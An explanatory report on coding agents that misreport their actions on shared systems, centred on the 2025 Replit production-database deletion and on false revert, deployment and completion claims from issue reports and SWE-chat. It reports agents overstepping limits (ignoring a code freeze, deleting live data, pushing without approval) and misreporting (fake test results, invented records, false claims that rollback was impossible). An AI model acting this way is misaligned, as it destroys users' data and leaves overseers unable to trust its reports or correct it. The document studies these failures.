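# When coding agents give false accounts of what they did to shared data and infrastructure

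## What counts as a misreported action, and what exclusion means

A coding agent is a language model that plans software work and carries it out itself by editing files, running commands and calling services. When it finishes, it writes a message about what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each step. The message therefore often becomes the main account of what changed, but it is sometimes false. This problem became widely known in July 2025 through an incident on the coding platform Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page, an agent reportedly deleted a live database and wrongly claimed that rollback was impossible.

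### The working loop and the systems around it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model builds a prompt from the user's request and a list of tools the model may call. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message.

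In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls the shell tool to print the file, receives its contents, and ends the turn with the message "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The model generates this message the way it generates any other text, and no step in the loop Bolin describes compares the message with the file.

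A user can check an agent's claim about a README by opening the file. Checking is harder, and mistakes do more harm, when the agent's tools reach systems that other people depend on. Production is the live system that real users rely on, and staging is a copy where developers test changes first. The separation between test and live systems can fail. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, a software engineer reported in July 2026 that an agent had wiped his production database during local testing because the project's address for the test database pointed to the live one.

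A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a system. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze in the Replit case as a protective measure against changes to production, but a freeze may be only an instruction. Rollback returns a system or database to an earlier saved state. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and any database changes. A credential is a password, key or token that lets anyone who holds it act on a system.

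The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including the accesses and operations in a given period. It defines an *audit trail* more strictly, as a record detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation, and many logs don't meet that standard.

### Three conditions for a misreport

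An account, in what follows, is whatever the agent says about its own actions, about the resulting state, or about whether anyone can reverse the damage. A record is evidence of what happened that does not depend on the agent's word. An account is a misreport if it meets three conditions:

- the action touched a shared resource, meaning a database, repository, deployment or service on which people other than the agent's current user depend;
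- the agent gave an account of the action;
- a record independent of the agent contradicts that account.

The definition covers only shared resources, which probably excludes most of what goes wrong in coding sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and label episodes in real coding sessions where a developer had to correct an agent. Of the 1,372 episodes with system damage, 75.80 percent affected the code or task at hand, 18.51 percent affected the state of the project (as when an agent put the wrong page on a live hosting target), and 3.57 percent affected external state. The rest affected the local environment or its configuration. Shared resources fall mainly in the project and external groups. The definition also excludes some severe losses, such as that of an investor whose agent deleted most of his Mac's home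 directory in July 2026, because the files were his own and nobody else depended on them.

Agents also claim actions that never took place, such as saying "I reverted the change" when they reverted nothing. The condition then applies to the resource the action would have touched.

An agent that alters a database and writes nothing about it has not misreported its action, even if it did great harm, because it made no statement that a record could contradict. But if the agent presents a list of changes as complete, one missing item makes the list false.

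Evidence contradicts an agent's report only if it concerns the same thing at the same time. When Yang and colleagues compared agents' claims with session records, they counted a later check only if it concerned the same target, conditions and state, and they allowed for changes between the claim and the check. If an agent reports at noon that a service is up, an outage at one o'clock does not make the report false.

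An unsupported claim does not count as a misreported action. It goes beyond what the record establishes, but nothing shows it to be false. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed one audio component for an application's silence. Neither the agent's observations nor later diagnostics isolated that component, though the explanation may have been right. The study counts both unsupported and contradicted claims as "unfaithful". That makes sense if the aim is to warn readers of reports, but a contradicted claim needs correction, while an unsupported one needs a check.

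Published categories do not exactly match the three conditions. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sort false or unverified accounts into deception, fabrication and false assurance. Their "deception" requires only that an agent claim to have done something without evidence that it did. They use these terms to describe patterns in the output, without implying anything about intent.

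A destructive act that the agent reports truthfully is not a misreport, however bad the damage. Al Hasan and Biswas treat destructive operations as a separate category, and an incident in that category may or may not also involve a false account. The distinction matters because an operator who gets a truthful account of a deletion can start recovery at once, but a false account may lead them to work on the wrong problem for the first hours.

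A misreport is not necessarily a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. Under this definition, a speaker who sincerely states something false has not lied, and a statement that turns out to be true can still be a lie if the speaker believed it was false. Database logs record operations rather than beliefs, so they can show that an account is false but not whether it was a lie.

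### What an account can be wrong about

An account can be wrong about five things. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What the account concerns | Invented account | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an action happened | "I restored the orders table." | The database log contains no restore command. |
| How far it reached | "I deleted only the test accounts." | The same command deleted 4,000 customer accounts. |
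| What state the system is in now | "The payments service is running normally." | The service has rejected every request since the change. |
| Whether anyone can undo the damage | "No backup exists." | The hosting company lists a snapshot from the night before. |
| Why the agent did it | "I emptied the queue because the disk was full." | The disk was 40 percent full at the time. |

These claims differ in how easily they can be checked against a record. One line in a log is often enough to show that an action happened, but a missing line proves nothing unless the log covers every action of that kind. Checking everything an action affected takes longer, because one command can set off others. Claims about the present state of a system go out of date, so checking them requires looking at the system again.

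Claims about whether damage can be undone are an odd case because they concern what is still possible, which a list of past commands cannot settle. Somebody has to look for a backup or try the restore. Yang and colleagues divide unfaithful claims into eleven subtypes, none specific to recovery; the nearest is a wrong rule about how a tool behaves. Yet a user who wrongly believes that the data are gone may rebuild by hand what a rollback would have returned, or overwrite the saved copy in the attempt, and one who wrongly believes that a backup exists may carry on with risky work.

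An agent's reasons for its actions are the hardest part of its account to check. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 48.17 percent of the episodes that they labelled inaccurate self-reporting, and their cause labels were among their less reliable ones, matching the human experts' labels 72 percent of the time. A record can contradict a stated reason that depends on a checkable fact, such as a full disk. In the screenshots that heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* transcribes, however, the Replit agent said it had run a command without permission "because I panicked". No log entry could confirm or refute that explanation, so under the three conditions it is an unsupported claim.

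### Exclusion and its four decisions

Exclusion means denying an agent access to a tool, data store or credential, either in advance or by withdrawing access after an incident. A prompt that forbids changes to production is not an exclusion, because the agent can still make them. Without a working production credential, the agent would have to find another way in. Operators must decide what to withhold in advance, when to suspend access, what access to withdraw, and when to restore it.

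An operator withholds access before any incident, when there is no account to assess, and can decide from the task alone. Al Hasan and Biswas call for "task-aware" access controls of this kind. But an agent usually has more than one route to a resource. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A credential in a readable file opens another route. Al Hasan and Biswas list a case that removing the database tool would not have prevented, in which an agent trying to resolve a connection error took production secrets from a local file and leaked them into an external service's logs.

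Suspension is a temporary stop while an incident is still unfolding and nobody knows exactly what happened. The agent's account has the most influence at this point because it arrives first. If the agent reports that a table is intact when half its rows are gone, the operator has a reason to let it continue, and its next command may delete the rest. Suspending the agent on weak evidence means losing some work, but letting it continue can mean losing the data.

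The operator decides later what access to withdraw, and that decision is meant to last. It depends on which tool or credential the agent used and how far the action reached, so an account that understates the reach will lead the operator to remove too little. A false reason does the most harm when the operator is deciding whether to restore access, because that decision depends on whether the conditions that led to the incident have changed. For example, an operator who believes an agent's false claim that a full disk caused the incident buys a larger disk and restores the same permissions.

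### Which evidence carries most weight

To find a misreport, an investigator needs to know both what the agent wrote and what happened. In the known cases, the strongest evidence of what happened is logs held by a provider, followed in order by session transcripts, the user's own posts, and the agent's later explanation.

A database host or cloud company logs operations as they run, regardless of what the agent later reports, so these logs come first as evidence. But if the agent and the developer share a credential, the log may show the same name for both. The provider also chooses what to publish, and when the agent is its own product, it has an interest in how the incident is perceived. Even a perfect log of database operations doesn't contain the agent's message, which is also needed to establish that the agent misreported its actions.

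The other half comes from the session transcript, which records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their output. The machine produces the output, but the agent's choice of command affects what the output shows. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent ran a code checker and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". Those lines showed that the check had run on 236 files, and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. Transcripts can also be incomplete, so an action missing from one may still have happened. Tang and colleagues inspected a sample of the episodes their software had extracted and found that the software sometimes attributed failures to the agent because project files or tool calls were missing from the log.

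Users' posts rank lower because the user selects what to show. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, documented the Replit incident in social media posts, and much of the press coverage rests on them. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) therefore reports the deletion as something he "has claimed". His screenshots are decent evidence of what the agent wrote but weaker evidence of what the database contained. The same caution applies to the 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed from public issue reports, because they say these reports frequently omit the user's exact prompts.

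The agent's own later explanation ranks last as evidence. As Bolin describes, each new message goes to the model together with the conversation so far, so an explanation that follows an accusation is partly a response to the accusation. In long sessions, Codex also replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in, so the details that the user asks about may be missing or incomplete. The engineer Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, observes that Lemkin pressed the Replit agent so hard that he asked it for a grovelling apology letter to the company's support staff. Text from such an exchange is poor evidence of what caused an error, and it is not conclusive evidence that an error occurred. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user's challenge, and for 56 of them the records did not show what state the work had been in.

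## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Almost everything known about the Replit case comes from Jason Lemkin's posts and screenshots and a public reply by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive. Nobody has published a database log. But Lemkin and Masad agree on several points, even though they had opposite interests in how the story looked. Those points are enough to show that the agent was wrong when it said nobody could recover the data, which is its best-known false statement. Lemkin's word is the only evidence for some of its other alleged falsehoods.

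### Eight days of building

Replit is a browser-based service where users describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code, a practice called vibe coding. Lemkin, who also invests in software companies, wanted to build "a commercial grade app" with it, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The app was to be a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack reports that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

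Reports disagree about when Lemkin started. TechTarget dates Day 4 of the experiment to July 13 and Day 8 to July 17, which makes July 10 the first day. Gil's article in Gizmodo says Lemkin's posts began on July 11, and CPO Magazine says he first used Replit on July 12. The difference doesn't affect the rest of this account, but the day numbers help to date the deletion because Lemkin labelled his posts with them. By SaaStr's own account, he put in more than 100 hours over nine days, or about eleven hours a day.

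By Day 8, before the deletion, Lemkin already expected the agent to make changes he had not asked for, overwrite code and make up data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. On July 17 he posted that it had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He complained that it hid bugs with fake data and fake reports and, worst of all in his view, lied about a unit test, a small automated check that one part of a program works as intended. TechTarget quotes the accusation but doesn't quote the agent's message about the test or any test output.

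Tom's Hardware also places the agent's apology email on Day 8. Lemkin had asked for the email and judged that it contained lies or half-truths. By this chronology, the apology came before the database was lost and concerned the fake data and the tests, though retellings tend to present it as an apology for the deletion.

Business Insider quotes Lemkin as telling the investment podcast 20VC that none of the people in a database of 4,000 existed. The episode, 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), came out on July 17. 20VC posted the video at 13:59 UTC, about 7 a.m. in California, so Lemkin must have recorded it before then.

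Despite all this, he ended the day in a good mood. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his post from the next morning, in which he wrote that they had rewritten the app's core pages and made them much better.

### The freeze and the deletion

Lemkin continued in the same post, "And then -- it deleted our production database." He labelled the post Day 9 but was describing the day before, so the deletion happened on the evening of July 17 or during the night that followed. Tom's Hardware gives Day 9 as the day Lemkin discovered the deletion, which is consistent with this timing.

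The code freeze in force at the time consisted only of instructions in the conversation. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and one directive that the agent later repeated back to Lemkin read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze. It also had no discussion-only mode, so the agent could still run commands when Lemkin only wanted to ask it a question. He knew that the agent did not reliably follow his instructions, since he wrote that it had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before it touched the database. In SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding*, he later estimated that such warnings cut unwanted changes by roughly 80 percent, which would still leave about one in five, but he gives no count to support the figure.

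The agent could reach live data because the app had only one database. SaaStr concedes it had never imagined that Replit would use the same database for development and live data. A command that would have been routine on a test copy therefore ran on the records SaaStr regarded as its production data.

It is less clear than most reports suggest which command deleted the data. In the screenshots, the agent named `npm run db:push`. This is plausible, because `npm run` starts a script defined in the project's own files, and scripts named `db:push` usually change a database's structure to match the code, which can delete tables and their contents. But the agent also wrote that it had acted after its queries came back empty. If they were empty before the command ran, either the rows were already gone or the agent was looking in the wrong place. A database log would show which. Masad confirmed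 in his reply that the agent deleted production data, but he did not name the command.

Fortune reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The more exact figures, 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, come from the agent's own message. SaaStr's later account repeats them, including the plus sign, which a count of rows would not normally have. SaaStr seems to have copied the agent's total instead of counting again after the restoration. The agent had invented people earlier in the same project, so a fresh count would have been useful. Still, the total is probably about right, because SaaStr had its data back when it wrote and would likely have noticed a large error.

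### The questioning and the rollback

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it answered yes in nearly the same words. It listed what it had done and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure". When Lemkin asked it to score the damage, it gave 95 out of 100. PC Gamer quotes another message in which the agent went through the freeze directives and wrote, "And I ignored all of it." The agent also said it had acted out of panic.

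These messages are hard to reconcile with reports that the agent denied what it had done. Athrappully (2025) reports a denial in the headline *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, but the exchange that Tom's Hardware quotes is an admission. The agent may have denied it earlier, in the unpublished part of the conversation, but the published screenshots that the press describes show no denial.

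The agent made a false statement about recovery. In a post dated July 18, Lemkin reported that the agent had assured him that Replit's built-in rollback did not support databases, that a rollback was "impossible in this case", and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He added in the same post that he had tried the rollback and it had worked, so the false belief lasted a day at most.

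Accounts differ on who restored the data. Lemkin and LatestLY say that he rolled the database back, and Fortune writes that he recovered the data "manually". Fast Company credits Replit. These versions may be compatible. Masad said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, July 18, so Replit could have helped with a rollback that Lemkin started. "Manually" may mean only that a person had to trigger the restoration because the agent had declared it impossible. No source says which checkpoint Lemkin returned to or whether every row was recovered.

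Masad replied publicly on July 20 that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He added that Replit had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state, and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. He also promised a refund and announced several changes, including separate databases for development and production.

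Lemkin kept using Replit, although Tom's Hardware had reported that he would not trust it with further projects. Within a week, he was objecting only to unsupervised access, and SaaStr quotes him as saying that agents "cannot be left alone with production data". SaaStr later described more than ten production applications that he had built by vibe coding with tools like Replit.

### The agent's statements one by one

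The table lists what the agent told Lemkin, or supplied to him as genuine, in roughly the order in which it happened.

| What the agent stated or supplied | What was true | How it became known | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests had passed (Lemkin's description) | The results were false, according to Lemkin | His post of July 17 | Weak: one witness, no test output |
| Reports on how the app was working | Fake, according to Lemkin | The same post | Weak: nobody has published the reports |
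| Records of about 4,000 people | None of the people existed | Lemkin on the 20VC podcast, as quoted by Business Insider | Moderate: one witness, no published rows |
| It had deleted the production database during a freeze | True | Screenshots, then Masad's reply | Strong: both sides agree on the deletion |
| It had run `npm run db:push` without asking | Plausible | The agent's own message | Weak: no command log |
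| The deletion removed 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies | Probably about right | The agent's count, which SaaStr repeats | Moderate: no independent count |
| It had "destroyed months of work" | The app was nine days old, though the contacts may have taken longer to collect | Lemkin's numbered posts | Unsettled |
| Rollback did not support databases | False | Replit's documentation and Lemkin's rollback | Strong |
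| It had destroyed all versions of the database | False: at least one usable version survived | Lemkin's rollback and Masad's statement about backups | Strong |

The last two rows are more credible than the rest because of who confirmed them. Replit had an interest in saying that backups existed, but the customer who lost the database said much the same, even though recovering the data made his loss smaller. Masad confirmed the deletion itself, an admission that damaged Replit.

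Lemkin is the only source for the claims about tests and reports. He was in a position to know, and the agent's later conduct makes his complaints believable, but neither the agent's message nor the test output is public. The guide includes similar examples, such as "fictional test results to make broken features appear functional", but doesn't identify the project or session they came from.

What the agent said about the unit tests was false but not a misreport, because the tests concerned an app still under construction rather than a shared resource. Whether the database counts as a shared resource is debatable. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for what it calls a quickly made pet project. But SaaStr describes live business records, Masad also used the word "production", and the AI Incident Database lists end users of the SaaStr database among those harmed. The database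 probably qualifies, and if so, the two statements about recovery are misreports. The admission of the deletion is a true account of a destructive act.

### When the fictional records appeared

Many accounts say the agent deleted the database and then replaced the records with invented people to hide the deletion. SFist (2025) writes that it "attempted to cover up the incident by fabricating reports and user data". OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the agent as fabricating data "to cover up the error". CPO Magazine instead treats the 4,000 fictional people as a separate fault, one of several things the agent added to the project on its own.

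The dates suggest that the fake records were a separate fault from the deletion. Lemkin complained about fake data and fake reports in his Day 8 post, and he said the deletion happened after that day's work ended. The podcast episode in which he described the 4,000 people was online on the morning of July 17, many hours before the deletion, so the agent cannot have invented those records to hide it. 20VC returned to the subject after the deletion in *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025), but that episode came out on July 24, after Business Insider had already quoted him.

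This argument holds only if Business Insider matched the quotation to the right episode. If it didn't, the Day 8 post would still show that some fake data existed before the deletion, but not that it was this set.

Lemkin gives a similar explanation in his guide, where he describes an agent that tries to solve a problem, fails several times and then produces data that make the attempt look successful. His first example is "thousands of fake user records when it can't connect to your real database". That passage does not mention Replit, but the guide draws on the same 100 hours of work, and the example closely resembles the 4,000 fake people.

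Readers probably merged the two events because the posts about them spread around the world together. On July 17 Lemkin used the phrase "covering up" to refer to bugs. The deletion followed within hours, and readers who saw the thread afterwards naturally took the cover-up to be about the deletion, the biggest event in it. SaaStr's account may have added to the confusion. It says that the agent "attempted to conceal the action", meaning the deletion, but its example of the agent's deception is the false statement about rollback. It never says that the agent replaced the deleted records with fictional people.

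The 4,000 records are therefore not evidence that the agent tried to hide the deletion, though it could have fabricated more afterward in a part of the conversation that nobody has published. The records still matter to operators because an agent that fills a database with invented people to get past a failed connection can mislead a user for days without destroying anything.

### The claim that nothing could be restored

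The agent made two false statements about recovery, and different evidence refutes each. It said that Replit's rollback did not cover databases at all, and that it had destroyed every version of this particular database.

Replit's documentation at the time listed database changes among the things a rollback undoes, which contradicts the agent's claim that rollback did not cover databases. The Stack criticizes Lemkin on this point because he could have read the documentation. But the documentation could not show whether this particular database was recoverable, since a bad enough deletion can leave a rollback feature with nothing to restore. Only trying the rollback could show that a usable version had survived.

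The reproach is also somewhat unfair. The documentation also says that a rollback "affects your entire development environment". Lemkin thought of the lost data as production data, and SaaStr had assumed that development used a different database. On that assumption, a careful reader of the manual could easily have concluded that the live records lay outside the rollback's reach. In fact there was one database for both purposes. The arrangement that had let an agent in development delete live records probably also let a development rollback bring them back. (In Replit's 2026 documentation the routes are separate: Replit lists checkpoint rollback for development databases and a point-in-time restore for production.)

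Masad's explanation was that the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation, and SaaStr accepts this. It accounts well for the false statement about the product. Many tools for restoring code leave databases alone, and an agent without information about Replit's checkpoints may answer on that basis. The explanation works less well for the claim that all versions were gone, which concerned what had happened to particular stored copies. Missing documentation can explain why the agent lacked the answer, but not why it made that claim instead of saying that it did not know.

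The agent's claim that no copies existed fits poorly with a cover-up. Somebody hiding a deletion would be expected to play down the loss, or to restore the data quietly before anyone looked, but this agent admitted the deletion and then described the damage as worse than it was. "Months of work" may also have overstated the loss, depending on how long the contacts had taken to collect. The claim might have discouraged the user from looking into the history, where he might have found out what the agent did. But in the exchange that Tom's Hardware quotes, the agent had already admitted the worst of it and had little left to hide.

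Lemkin's general theory does not explain the false statement about recovery either. A week later he said that Claude "'lies' to make you happy (especially after the third ask)". That could explain what he reported on Day 8, because passing tests, a working data connection and a full set of users would all please a user. But no user would be pleased to hear that a database is gone for good. The likeliest explanation for that statement seems to be a lack of information combined with a conversation that was already about a disaster, though the published messages do not support a firmer conclusion.

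A user who has learned to distrust good news from an agent would have checked the tests but still believed the bad news about the backup. An admission of serious fault also tends to sound honest, and here the agent that made one also made the false statement about recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known then what he later learned, he would have challenged the agent "and found out … it was wrong".

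If Jason Lemkin had kept believing the agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible, he could have lost the data while diligently trying to repair the database. SaaStr writes that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery". Each hour of repairs would have made a rollback harder to justify, because rolling back would have discarded the new work too. Cutting off the agent's access would have stopped further damage but would not have corrected his false belief about the backup.

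According to the same documentation, a rollback also reverts the AI conversation context, so a user who restores the data before saving the conversation may lose the agent's statements from the workspace. Lemkin's screenshots are partial, but without them there might now be no public evidence of what the agent wrote.

### What Replit confirmed and what remains unpublished

Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data, that backups existed, and that the agent lacked documentation it should have had. In the versions of his reply that the press reproduced, he did not address the allegations about the 4,000 fictional people, the fake reports or the unit tests. Those allegations therefore lack a second source, though his silence does not amount to a denial.

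He also promised to "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV, but Replit does not appear to have published one. No independent investigator seems to have examined the project either. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1152, based on five reports, and uses the word "reportedly" in its title. Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack pointed out at the time.

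The gap has let errors persist. The OECD's summary refers to "permanent data loss", and CPO Magazine describes the agent as "irrevocably deleting" the user's work, although Lemkin had corrected that claim on July 18, within a day of the deletion. However the error arose, the agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered now appears as fact in a catalogue that people consult to learn what AI systems have done.

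Three documents would settle most of the open questions. The database log would show when the rows disappeared, which command removed them, and whether the earlier queries had really come back empty. The full conversation would show whether the agent ever denied the deletion, and whether it raised recovery itself or was answering a question that already assumed the data was lost. The test output from July 17 would show whether Lemkin's most serious complaint about that day was correct. Replit presumably held the first, and Lemkin at least part of the other two.

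## False claims that a change was reverted, delivered or deployed

The Replit agent was wrong about whether anyone could restore a lost database. In a more routine kind of false account, an agent does real work, such as editing a file or fixing a bug, and then reports that the shared system is already in a state it has not reached. Such a report can do harm even if no data disappear, and most of it may be accurate.

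Most of the cases below involve Git, a program that keeps a project's history. Git stores the history as commits, each a saved set of changes, and arranges them in branches, which are parallel lines of work. Pushing copies commits from one machine to a repository on a server. A diff lists the differences between two versions of the files.

### A revert that left the change in place

On September 30, 2025, a developer complained in GitHub issue #8549 about a session with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Al Hasan and Biswas summarize the complaint and quote from it. The developer had asked the agent to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers, and had set one rule: "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code."

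The agent nevertheless changed `wrangler.toml`, the file that holds the project's deployment settings, and the system then failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said that it had reverted the file and that `git diff` showed no changes. According to the developer, the changes were still there.

The complaint leaves unclear how much the agent had undone. The developer wrote in one line that it "didn't complete the revert", which suggests a partial attempt, and in another simply that the file wasn't reverted. The agent may have made its claim about the diff without running the command, or misread the output, or the output may really have been empty. By default, `git diff` shows only unstaged changes, so an edit no longer appears once someone stages or commits it, even though it is still in the file. The developer also complained that the agent had pushed code without waiting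 for approval, so the agent had probably committed something during the session, but there is no evidence that this included the settings file.

Al Hasan and Biswas quote the developer's description of the diff rather than the diff itself. The case therefore depends on one user's word.

In the same issue, the developer described a production crash that the false revert did not cause. The agent had also added an Amazon file-storage library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare Workers, and production went down with an error about `DOMParser`, a component that web browsers provide. The developer had to do an emergency rollback. The settings file caused the separate failure at startup.

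If an agent falsely claims to have reverted a change to a settings file, a developer who believes it will tend to rule out that file when investigating why the system won't start, even though the fault is there. The violation also appears resolved, so the agent keeps the access it has just misused.

### Production that was healthy but out of date

Yang and colleagues found three better-documented cases in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In all three, a user challenged the agent's claim and the agent admitted it was false.

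In the first, r4587, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A push usually only starts a deployment. A server then builds the new code into a program, the hosting system starts that program as a new process, and a step called promotion makes it the version that users reach. Until promotion, users normally still get the old version.

The agent had a promotion result showing a healthy service, but the result was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. Yang and colleagues do not quote the request or the user's challenge.

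"Deployed and healthy" was true of the older commit, but the report was false because the user would naturally take it to be about the fix. The agent could have avoided the mistake without any further access, since the promotion result already included the commit that had been promoted.

The agent may only have reported the deployment too early. If the new build started a few minutes later and ran properly, the claim became true and did little harm. But a build can fail, and then the old version usually stays up and users see no outage. Yang and colleagues warn that a reviewer who accepts a false deployment status may skip a security check or rely on a fix that the running version lacks. If the fix was meant to close a security hole, the hole stays open while the team believes it is closed.

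### A fix that missed its pull request

In case r4055, the agent did the work too late. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, usually the project's main branch. When a maintainer merges it, the main branch receives whatever the proposed branch contains at that moment. Commits pushed to the proposed branch afterwards stay there until another pull request brings them in.

An agent fixed a release workflow, the automated steps that build and publish new versions of a project. It pushed the fix to the pull request's branch and told the user that the fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not include it.

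Pushing to the branch of an open pull request updates the pull request, so the agent's inference would usually have been correct. It was wrong here only because the pull request had already been merged.

If a maintainer had believed the agent, they could have published the next version with the faulty workflow. The user would also have had no reason to open the second pull request that the fix now needed. Somebody might have found the commit weeks later on a branch everyone considered finished, or deleted the branch in a routine clean-up.

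### "Done" after a push to the wrong repository

Yang and colleagues describe the discovery and repair in the most detail for case r6748. The agent's task was to update a pull request from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository under the contributor's own account. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed a branch and reported "Done."

The agent had pushed to the wrong place, creating a new branch in the main repository when the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts, which are changes that Git cannot combine automatically.

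The agent's first attempt at a repair also failed. It looked up which branch the pull request tracked and pushed to a branch with the expected name, but the pull request did not change. It then discovered that it had been pushing to the main repository. It added the fork as a destination, fetched the current version of the contributor's branch and pushed the merge commit there. This time it checked that the pull request pointed to the new commit and no longer had conflicts.

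The tests were good evidence about the merged code, which seems to have been fine, since the same commit eventually went to the right place. But the tests could not show where the code had gone. Yang and colleagues therefore classify r6748 as unfinished work, whereas they classify r4055 as work that the agent credited to the wrong version. The difference matters because the cases needed different repairs. In r6748 the agent had to push an existing commit somewhere else, in r4055 someone had to open a new pull request, and in r4587 waiting may have been enough.

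### The Gemini CLI file loss

A case from July 2025 involves the same kind of reasoning but does not meet the definition of a misreport, because the files belonged to one person. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had permanently deleted his files.

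Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent correctly said it could not rename a folder while inside it, and suggested creating the new folder first. The command to create it reportedly failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. Vanlightly's *Remediation* says that the agent then ran the move commands, listed the original folder, saw no files there and declared this stage of the work complete. Gupta discovered the problem when he could not find the new folder, and he asked the agent to undo the move. After several attempts, the agent told him it had lost his data.

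Nobody has established how the files disappeared. Gupta wrote that when the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames each file to the destination's name, so every file overwrote the one before it. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a commenter quotes Gupta's warning that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Another commenter replied that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name. A third claimed that it creates the missing folder, which contradicts both earlier claims. A fourth pointed out that overwriting would have left one file under the new name, and that the session's output showed no such file.

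Press accounts describe the new folder as a subfolder, but the commands that commenters quote would have put it beside the original folder. The agent could not search there, as it told Gupta, so some files may have survived there unseen, though this is far from certain. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* says Gupta's GitHub post has been deleted. The AI Incident Database still links to what it calls a purported record of the full session.

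If Gupta's account is right, the agent made two mistakes. It treated a failed command as a success. Then, before declaring success, it checked the original folder, found it empty, and took that as proof that the files had reached the new one. The original folder would also have been empty if the commands had destroyed the files. WinBuzzer repeats Gupta's criticism that the agent never checked whether it had created the new folder.

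Vanlightly argues that an agent whose picture of a system no longer matches the system's real state may be the wrong one to repair the damage, because it would plan the repair from the same picture. The first repair in r6748 supports him, since the agent pushed to the main repository again. The same agent then found and corrected its mistake in the second repair, which counts against a general rule. By then the user had reported the conflicts and the pull request had not changed after the second push, so the agent had new information from outside its own account. Gemini CLI's user also objected, but that agent could not look beyond the project folder. An agent can probably repair some mistakes of this kind if it can read the real state of the system first.

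### From a true signal to a false status

In each of these cases, the agent reported something it had not observed. It had observed something else, which was usually true.

| Case | What was true | What the agent reported | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue #8549 | `git diff` may have printed nothing | The settings file was back to normal | A comparison with the last commit before the session |
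| r4587 | The push succeeded and the running service was healthy | The fix was live | The commit that the running process came from |
| r4055 | The branch contained the fix | The pull request contained the fix | The time of the merge |
| r6748 | 225 tests passed and a push succeeded | The work on the pull request was done | The latest commit on the pull request |
| Gemini CLI | The original folder was empty | The files had moved | A listing of the new folder |

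An observation supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. In r4587, the healthy service was not evidence that the fix was live, because users would have had a healthy service either way. In r6748, the 225 passing tests were not evidence of where the agent pushed the code, because they would have passed wherever it went. The observations in the last column would probably have been different if the agents' claims had been true. For example, if the fix had been running, the process would have come from a different commit.

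More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because none of the 225 that passed checked where the push went. A long list of successful checks can even mislead readers, because it gives them a reason to trust the one statement that nobody checked.

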